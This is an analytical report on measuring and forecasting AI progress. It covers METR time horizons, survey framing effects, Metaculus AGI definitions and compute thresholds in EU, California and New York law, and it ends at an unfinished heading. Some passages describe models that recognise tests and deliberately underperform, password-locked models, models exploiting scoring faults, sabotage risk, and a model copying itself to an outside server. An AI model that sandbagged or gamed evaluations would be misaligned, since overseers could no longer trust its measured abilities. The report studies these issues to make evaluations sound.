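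Companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes, which is a much weaker sign of automated research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind said AI wrote most of its production code, but the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

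These findings are compatible because writing code is only part of research. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time, and the rest is spent waiting for training runs, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 64% as long, so research speeds up by a factor of about 1.6. Even instant coding would raise the factor only to 1.7. In either case, AI could be writing 50% or 99% of the code.

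On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. AI could be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, for instance if improvements have become harder to find. Things may also have changed since October, but the October report is better evidence about speed than an interview remark because it included measurements.

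Tests of individual research tasks suggest why automation has gone further in some parts of research than in others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving *inference* (running a trained model).

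*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on a whole piece of research. The models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computer time on experiments. So far the test compares models against only one technique, and matching a published success is a demanding standard, since most human research projects don't produce one either. Still, the test is closer than a count of lines of code to Anthropic's idea of replacing researchers.

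### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was hard to tell what a benchmark score meant in practice. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR plots its success rate against the logarithm of the human time, so that each doubling of task length takes up the same distance on the chart, and fits an S-shaped *logistic curve*:

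chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × d))

Here *d* is the number of times you would have to double the task's length to reach the 50% horizon. It is negative for tasks longer than the horizon. The slope, *s*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and e is about 2.718.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling. For an 80% chance of success, e^(−0.7d) has to equal 0.25, where *d* is the number of doublings by which the task is shorter than 16 hours. That makes *d* equal to 1.39 ÷ 0.7, or about 2, so the 80% horizon is about 4 hours.

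| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 67% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 33% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised with its accounts should care more about that figure than about the 16 hours. A criminal who can try many times and needs only one success might be content with a 20% success rate. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

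The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

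### The latest horizons

Horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two models released ten weeks apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the newer model could do nearly every task in the test. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

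METR published a new set of tasks in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon, meaning the length of task that models can complete, has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

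Some of the new tasks require judgment and have no answer that a computer can check. In one, models had to design a test for METR to use in its research. METR's staff judged none of the tests good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

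### How far to trust the horizon

The number of hours is much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) acknowledged that, before the November update, professionals had completed and timed only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. The times for the rest were estimates, as are most of the human times in the new set.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's professionals were systematically faster or slower than others by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then really be 5 hours or 28. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler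 couldn't test for that.

Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that the difficulty of a task for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily after that. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

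The other doubts concern what the tasks leave out. The tasks come almost entirely from software, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously. They have complete instructions and clear criteria for success, while real projects depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee, not someone who knows the project well. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

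Companies' own data suggest that the gap is large. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam calculated time horizons from figures that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published about tasks their employees gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were more than 30 times higher. The comparison is rough because employees don't choose tasks as a test designer would, but differences in task selection would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap.

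These are good reasons not to treat a 40-hour horizon as proof that a model can replace an employee for a week, but weaker reasons to dismiss the measure. Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark papers didn't estimate their uncertainty, whereas METR publishes data that lets outsiders find these faults. The horizon is also a useful unit for threat models. If a stage of an attack takes an expert three hours, testers can check how often a model completes software tasks of that length.

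### When testers miss an ability

A low score may mean only that the testers didn't bring out a model's full ability. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and tuning they use to bring it out. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its safety evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

The second omission can greatly change a result. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Reporting only the 10% would understate the danger from an attacker who can make 20 attempts and tell when one has worked.

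Elicitation cannot prove that an ability is absent, because someone may later find a better method. But testers only need to match the effort that the people in their threat model could make. A novice with a few thousand dollars can download the best public methods and tools without having to invent them, so testers need to use those too. Matching a government's hackers takes much more effort. Testers can then set the threshold below the dangerous level to leave room for better methods, and repeat the test when better tools appear.

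METR takes several of these precautions. Its staff first try different tools on a small set of practice tasks, then check whether the model ran out of time or computing budget in the full test. They also look for the opposite mistake, in which a model gets credit for exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task.

### Models that behave differently under test

A model might recognize a test and do worse on purpose, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. The assessment of weapons risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic expects AI to become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

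The best reply is that testers can train a model in addition to questioning it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless a prompt contained a password. They then trained the models further without the password, and a few good demonstrations of a task were often enough to restore the full ability.

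This is encouraging for tests of capability, but the researchers had created the hidden abilities themselves, and a model that underperforms without being made to might respond differently. The training also needs demonstrations, which are harder to supply when the model is more skilled than any human. Further training does little for alignment evaluations, because training a model to do its best shows what it can do but not how it would have behaved without signs of being observed.

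Judging what a model can do has also become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for AI research capability, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. This is a sensible response, because safeguards against sabotage are useful even if the capability estimate is wrong.

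### From a test score to real harm

A high score can also overstate the danger. METR's overview of AGI cites a 2024 OpenAI test in which a model's instructions for chemical and biological threats were rated better than experts' instructions 72% of the time. Someone with good instructions would still have to obtain materials, do laboratory work and avoid arrest, so better instructions add little to the danger if one of those steps is the bottleneck.

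Trials with real novices, such as the one in the hospital example, reduce this gap because they measure what people manage to do. But they are slow and expensive, and for the worst harms testers can only use harmless substitutes for the real task. Developers can save money by starting with cheap written tests. If a model fails even the easy questions despite good elicitation, they have some reason to skip the trial. A pass is a reason to run the trial, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model is dangerous.

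A gap between tests and reality also matters more for some harms than for others. Kapoor's "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work appears in several measures of AI research. Epoch AI, for example, found that progress had sped up on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Computers can't easily check whether a research direction is promising, so results on checkable tasks probably overstate how close AI is to replacing researchers.

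METR's tasks are more informative about hacking, because an intruder usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked and can try again. The main difference is that a real network has defenders, who may notice the failed attempts.

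## How much does the choice of definition change a forecast?

Tests like METR's show what models can do now, but companies and governments also have to plan for models that don't exist yet. To estimate when such models might arrive, forecasters need a description of the event they are predicting, and a small change in that description can move the estimate by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

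In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work, and worded the question in two ways. One group of 1,714 gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 gave dates for full automation of labour, which requires the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

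An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. The instructions for both questions were to estimate when automation would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. Respondents were assigned one question or the other at random, so the two groups probably held nearly the same views. The gap between their answers was not due to chance, since it appeared in all three surveys in the series up to then.

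| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Asking about occupations instead of tasks pushes the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) back by at least 69 years, whereas seven years of research, including the launch of ChatGPT, brought it forward by 14 years.

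Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But that difference could explain much of the gap only if respondents thought a major disruption quite likely. The occupation group had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case first may well lead people to give a later date for all occupations.

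In the survey's preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest two further possibilities. Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or they may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instruction not to. The occupations they named as the last to be automated count somewhat against the first possibility. Computing and mathematical jobs were the largest group, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Most respondents didn't name manual jobs such as plumbing, and many named jobs like their own. Programming has since become one of the kinds of work in which AI has advanced furthest.

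The wording had less effect on respondents' 10% estimates. They gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. The choice of question would therefore mislead someone preparing for the earliest plausible date less than someone who looked only at the 50% figure.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

Even when the milestone was worded identically, the forecast depended on how the survey asked the question. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was within three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

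Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the survey gives them equal weight. The published date of 2047, 24 years away at the time of the survey, combines the two, though almost nobody who quotes it mentions this.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes pooling the answers about tasks with those about occupations. It recommends this with only moderate confidence, and recommends with much more confidence that reports show how widely individual answers vary. Pooling makes sense if both groups were predicting the same event and the wording only shifted their answers slightly. If the occupation group was instead predicting when AI would be adopted, the pooled figure would average the dates of two different events and would not be a forecast of either.

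None of this makes the survey a bad one. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers, got replies from 15%, and tested the questions by having people think aloud while answering. They ask about the same topic in several ways because they know wording matters. Other surveys may have equally large framing effects that nobody has looked for. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the dates as rough estimates.

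A newer round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives results from late 2024, and its full title describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions and methods. They regard this direction as robust but the dates themselves as highly sensitive to wording. They also caution that definitions don't explain all the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

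### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a series of surveys of AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The same panelists answered several questions about advanced AI in that wave, so their answers show how much a forecast date depends on the question.

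One question defined AGI by job performance. A commercially available system qualifies if it meets both of these conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

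The median expert gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. The median expert thought that assumption only 80% likely to hold, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), or about 2057. Combining medians like this is only approximate, but dropping the assumption makes a large difference, of about seven years.

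The LEAP definition also looks easier to meet than HLMI in most respects. It leaves out physical work, lets the machine fail at a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost more than a person. Yet the panel's date is later than 2047, the date researchers gave for HLMI two and a half years earlier. The panel consists of different people, and its definition is demanding in requiring the 90th percentile in *every* occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could make the date later. A footnote in the institute's own announcement gives a different standard, paraphrasing the definition as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".

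Another question used METR's time horizon. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. All three groups' median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. The longest was about 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

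On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The model had nearly reached the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours with more than seven months of the year to go. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's November results suggest for the 50% horizon, that would take about five months, which points to October 2026 rather than 2030.

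The panel also forecast AI's place on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. For 2040, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8, a 24% chance of being at level 9 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Among panelists who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

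Levels 9 and 10 correspond roughly to transformative AI, and the experts' chances for them add up to 35% by 2040. Their chance of AGI by 2039 is only about 20% (0.8 × 0.25). The first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the higher figure for transformative AI suggests that experts consider it more likely that AI will matter as much as agriculture than that it will beat top professionals at every office job. A forecaster could report either number as "the experts' view of advanced AI".

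### When a vote share is not a probability

In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, panelists considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. They estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one, in 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported the average answer for the rapid scenario as "a 23% chance".

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the survey's question and the report. Its author thought the slow scenario was already very ambitious, since it included AI that could do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. With no option for stagnation, the scenarios might pull forecasts upwards. The author also pointed out that a predicted vote share isn't a probability. If an election model expects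 a candidate to get 55% of the vote, their chance of winning may be 80% or 90%.

Two panelists could both answer 23% and mean different things. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. The other might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Only the second panelist is giving roughly a 23% chance of rapid progress.

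One of the survey's authors replied that "best matching" lets panelists choose the slow scenario even if they expect less progress than it describes. Some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author also argued that no single question can meet every reasonable requirement, so readers should treat LEAP as a portfolio of questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point about probabilities, and by early December 2025 it had reworded the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement where many people had first seen the figure.

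The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids this problem. It also depends on what panelists will say in the future, but it asks for the probability that more than half of them will agree.

The complaint about the scenarios is harder to settle. Only a second version of the question, with a stagnation scenario added, could show how much the original three scenarios influenced the answers. Events have since made the slow scenario look less ambitious, but that doesn't prove the question was neutral when the panel answered it.

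### An Atari game in a definition of general AI

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. One of its most quoted AI questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which a user called Anthony wrote. News reports often shorten it to "when will we have AGI?" It actually asks when a single system will be able to do all of the following:

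- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers.
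- Learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The four tests were sensible choices in 2020, when each was hard for AI in a different way. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a count that the business professor Ethan Mollick posted in February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. But these are three different models, and the question requires one system to pass all four tests. The SAT condition also requires that the system be trained on fewer than ten SAT papers. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, which contains far more than that, so a model that can prove research-level theorems might still fail the school mathematics condition because of its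 training data.

The Turing-test condition depends on the Loebner Prize, a competition that last ran in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on it too, and Metaculus closed that question in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

The main Metaculus question, on "weakly general AI", was still open in the second half of 2026. Its median forecast was April 2027 in early September 2025, October 2027 by the end of that October, and June 2028 by June 2026. The median moved 14 months further into the future even though models improved greatly. Over roughly the same period, the longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured rose from about 2 hours to 12 or more. Later in 2026, the median came back to September 2027.

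A companion question about "general AI" includes a test of robotics, so it should be considerably harder. Its median was June 2033 in October 2025, and within a year it had moved two and a half years earlier, to November 2030. The median for the easier question moved by only about six weeks. The likeliest explanation is that forecasters on the easier question had come to predict mainly whether anyone would bother to test a leading model on an old video game under the question's exact rules, and whether Metaculus's moderators would accept the result, rather than what AI could do.

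### How one condition can set the date

Simple arithmetic shows why a single item matters so much. Suppose that by some date three of the conditions each have a 95% chance of being met and the fourth has a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.257, or about 26%.

If the first three items were certain, the probability of the whole list would rise only to 30%. Raising the fourth item from 30% to 60% would double the probability of the whole list, to 51%. The forecast for the list therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth item, even if nobody cares about that item.

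In practice the conditions aren't independent, because a better model is more likely to meet all of them. This can raise the joint chance, but only to 30% at most, the chance of the least likely condition. However the conditions are related, the joint chance also can't be lower than 15%, because the chances of failure add up to at most 85%. Since a whole list can't be more likely to be met than any one of its items, its 50% date can never be earlier than the 50% date for its slowest item.

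Definitions with the word "every" are also lists, only much longer. Machines can't meet such a definition before they can do the hardest task on the list, but forecasters don't always follow this logic. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics within 27 years, but a 50% chance of outdoing people at *every* task within only 24. The two forecasts are consistent only if a problem that no person has solved doesn't count as a task for human workers. More likely, people who hear "every task" think of typical tasks and don't look for the hardest one.

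### Which forecasts went wrong

Most long-range forecasts are unresolved, but forecasters have made enough short-range ones to show a pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The table lists some of these predictions. LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
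|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
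| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment (most forecasters) | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so typical forecasters missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

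The largest miss was in mathematics. In the late-2024 survey of researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading forecasters in the summer of 2026 still gave it a 5% chance of happening that year.

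Alexander calls AI an anomaly in forecasting. Specialised AI programs now forecast elections and other ordinary events as well as the best humans, but both have underestimated AI progress every year. This may be partly because forecasters expected the faster trend that began in 2024 to slow down again. Todd says he often forecast progress midway between the old and new trends, and that AI stayed on the new one.

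Forecasts missed by the most on capability, by less on revenue and use, and not at all on the whole economy. This doesn't show that people are better at forecasting impact, because large economies rarely change much in 18 months, which makes "no large effect yet" an easy forecast to get right over that period. If growth does take off, the people who were right about 2026 could be badly wrong about 2036. Revenue is also a kind of impact, and it exceeded expectations.

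Forecasters did not always expect too little. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that they expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance during 2025 on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. By the time of the interim scoring, a model had passed the median human expert, a much lower bar. METR's result was also an average over five of the tasks, while the question asked about all seven. Such mismatches are common because testers change their tests for good reasons and don't usually consult forecasters.

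### Crisp questions and relevant ones

Forecasters prefer precise questions because everyone can agree on the answer afterwards, but the events people most want to know about are often the hardest to define precisely. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 survey complained that dates for HLMI and full automation are little help in predicting when AI might kill everyone, because it could do so before anyone had observed either milestone. HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, including many that have nothing to do with seizing power. A dangerous system could therefore come well before HLMI, so a forecast of HLMI in 2047 doesn't imply that the years before then are safe.

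Making a definition easier to verify can make it worse, because the event that observers can verify may only partly match what you want to know. The point of no return raises this problem for growth statistics, and it also arises for definitions based on capability. Suppose you worry about AI escaping human control. You could ask forecasters when that will happen, but if it does, nobody may be in a position to score the answers. You could instead ask when a model will first copy itself to an outside server in a test. Observers can verify that, but a model might do it in a badly secured test and pose no danger anywhere else.

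LEAP's questions fall at both ends of this range. The time-horizon question is precise enough that a single update from METR nearly settled the 2026 forecast, but its tasks are almost all software. The Technological Richter Scale addresses what most people mean when they ask whether AI will be a big deal, but no instrument could distinguish a level 8 technology from a level 9 one. Having a panel vote on the answer makes such a question possible to score, though forecasters are then predicting what a few hundred people will think about what AI has done, rather than what AI will do.

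Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing questions by what someone would do with the answer. They propose that planners name observable events that would make them reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. The first would be fairly easy to check, but people would disagree about how to measure AI's share of research, the same problem Anthropic had with its own threshold.

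They also recommend conditional questions. If officials know only that an event has a 20% chance of happening, they can't tell whether anything they do would change it. It would be more useful to know that the chance is 25% without a certain policy and 15% with it. Alexander warns that even these numbers can be misleading, because governments may adopt the policy only in circumstances that already make the event more or less likely.

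### What makes a good forecasting target

The successes and failures of these questions suggest some practical tests for anyone writing a new one:

- Two strangers who disagree about AI should be able to agree on whether the event has happened. This rules out relying on a prize that may stop running.
- Every condition should matter to the person who will use the forecast. If one doesn't, it should be a separate question, since it could set the date for all the others.
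- The wording should say whether the event is that AI *could* do something, that a product on sale does it, that people widely use the product, or that society has changed as a result. It should also say whether physical work counts and how much the AI may cost.
- The measure needs room above the best current models, and someone has to be willing to keep running it. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years of release.
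- The event should come early enough for people to act on it.
- Different ways of asking should give similar dates. Writers can check this by giving two versions to random halves of a group, as Grace and colleagues did.

No definition passes all of these tests, and the three families fail in different places.

| Test | Imitation | Capability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can strangers agree that it happened? | Yes, if the rules name the judges, the time limit and the pass mark | Yes, if someone keeps running the test | Usually for the change itself, rarely for whether AI caused it |
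| Does it matter to the user? | For fraud and impersonation, but little else | Depends entirely on the choice of tasks | Yes, for questions about work and the economy |
| Does it stay informative? | Poorly, once machines pass | Only with new and harder tasks | Yes, since growth and profit have no top score |
| Does it leave time to act? | Some, for fraud | Usually the most | Often too little |

A capability definition is better for anyone who wants a warning, but only if the tasks are well chosen, and even a reasonable choice can become outdated, as *Montezuma's Revenge* did. An impact definition is better for a pension fund or a labour ministry, which mainly needs to know what will happen to wages and employment and can adjust as the figures come in. An imitation test is a good target for a bank that wants to know when it can no longer trust a voice on the telephone.

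Some bad questions are also easy to fix. Metaculus could split "weakly general AI" into four questions and show a date for each. Three would probably have resolved by now, and readers would see that the remaining date is for playing a video game.

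## What should trigger a legal or policy duty?

A poorly chosen legal definition can leave a dangerous model unregulated, or expose an engineer to prosecution for building a harmless one. The same mistake in a forecasting question, such as making it depend on an old video game, at worst puts a misleading date on a website. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the choice of definition can strongly affect how well authorities enforce a law. Developers also have more influence over a legal threshold than forecasters have over a forecast. They build the model, usually run the tests, and bear the consequences if the result goes against them.

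A threshold therefore needs several things that a forecast can often do without:

- Developers can tell whether a duty applies to them, preferably before they pay for training.
- Somebody can take the measurement before any harm happens.
- Developers can't easily stay below the line while building much the same product.
- The rule names who decides that a model has crossed the line.
- Officials can move the line as the technology changes, by a procedure that everyone knows beforehand.

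### Compute thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models for weaknesses and reporting serious incidents. A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. This comparison would be hard to apply on its own, so Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total.

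The provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, the quality of its data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The European rule therefore starts from compute but lets officials consider capability and impact.

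California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is simpler. It covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the law by dividing training into stages. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In effect, the state uses compute and revenue to determine which developers have these duties, and lets them set the capability thresholds themselves.

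In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended Act largely follows California's, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

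### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but that is hard to measure, so they use compute, which is easy to count, as a proxy. It is a reasonable proxy because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A developer has to plan and pay for the computers in advance, so it can work out its legal position before training starts. An auditor can check the total against invoices and machine logs. Few organisations can afford 10^26 operations, so the rule does not affect university groups and small companies.

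But the compute needed to reach a given capability falls as methods improve. Suppose developers' methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year. A model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 4 × 10^25 next year and 4.4 × 10^24 in three years. Training a model with the same capability would exceed California's compute threshold now, fall below it next year, and fall below Europe's two years after that.

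Training compute also leaves out whatever happens after training. Changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 98.6%. Through *distillation*, which means training a small model on a large one's answers, a developer can give the small model much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the operations. A specialised model trained on biological data could be dangerous in one field while staying far below either threshold. The thresholds can also cover weak models, since a company can spend a fortune on a large model that turns out badly.

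These faults matter less if crossing a compute threshold leads only to further review. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung use compute this way, as a first filter before capability tests. The threshold should be set low, because testing a harmless model unnecessarily is better than leaving a dangerous one untested. Officials also need a way to review smaller models that look worrying. The European Commission can do this through its power of designation. California's law has no equivalent, although a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

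### A secret benchmark

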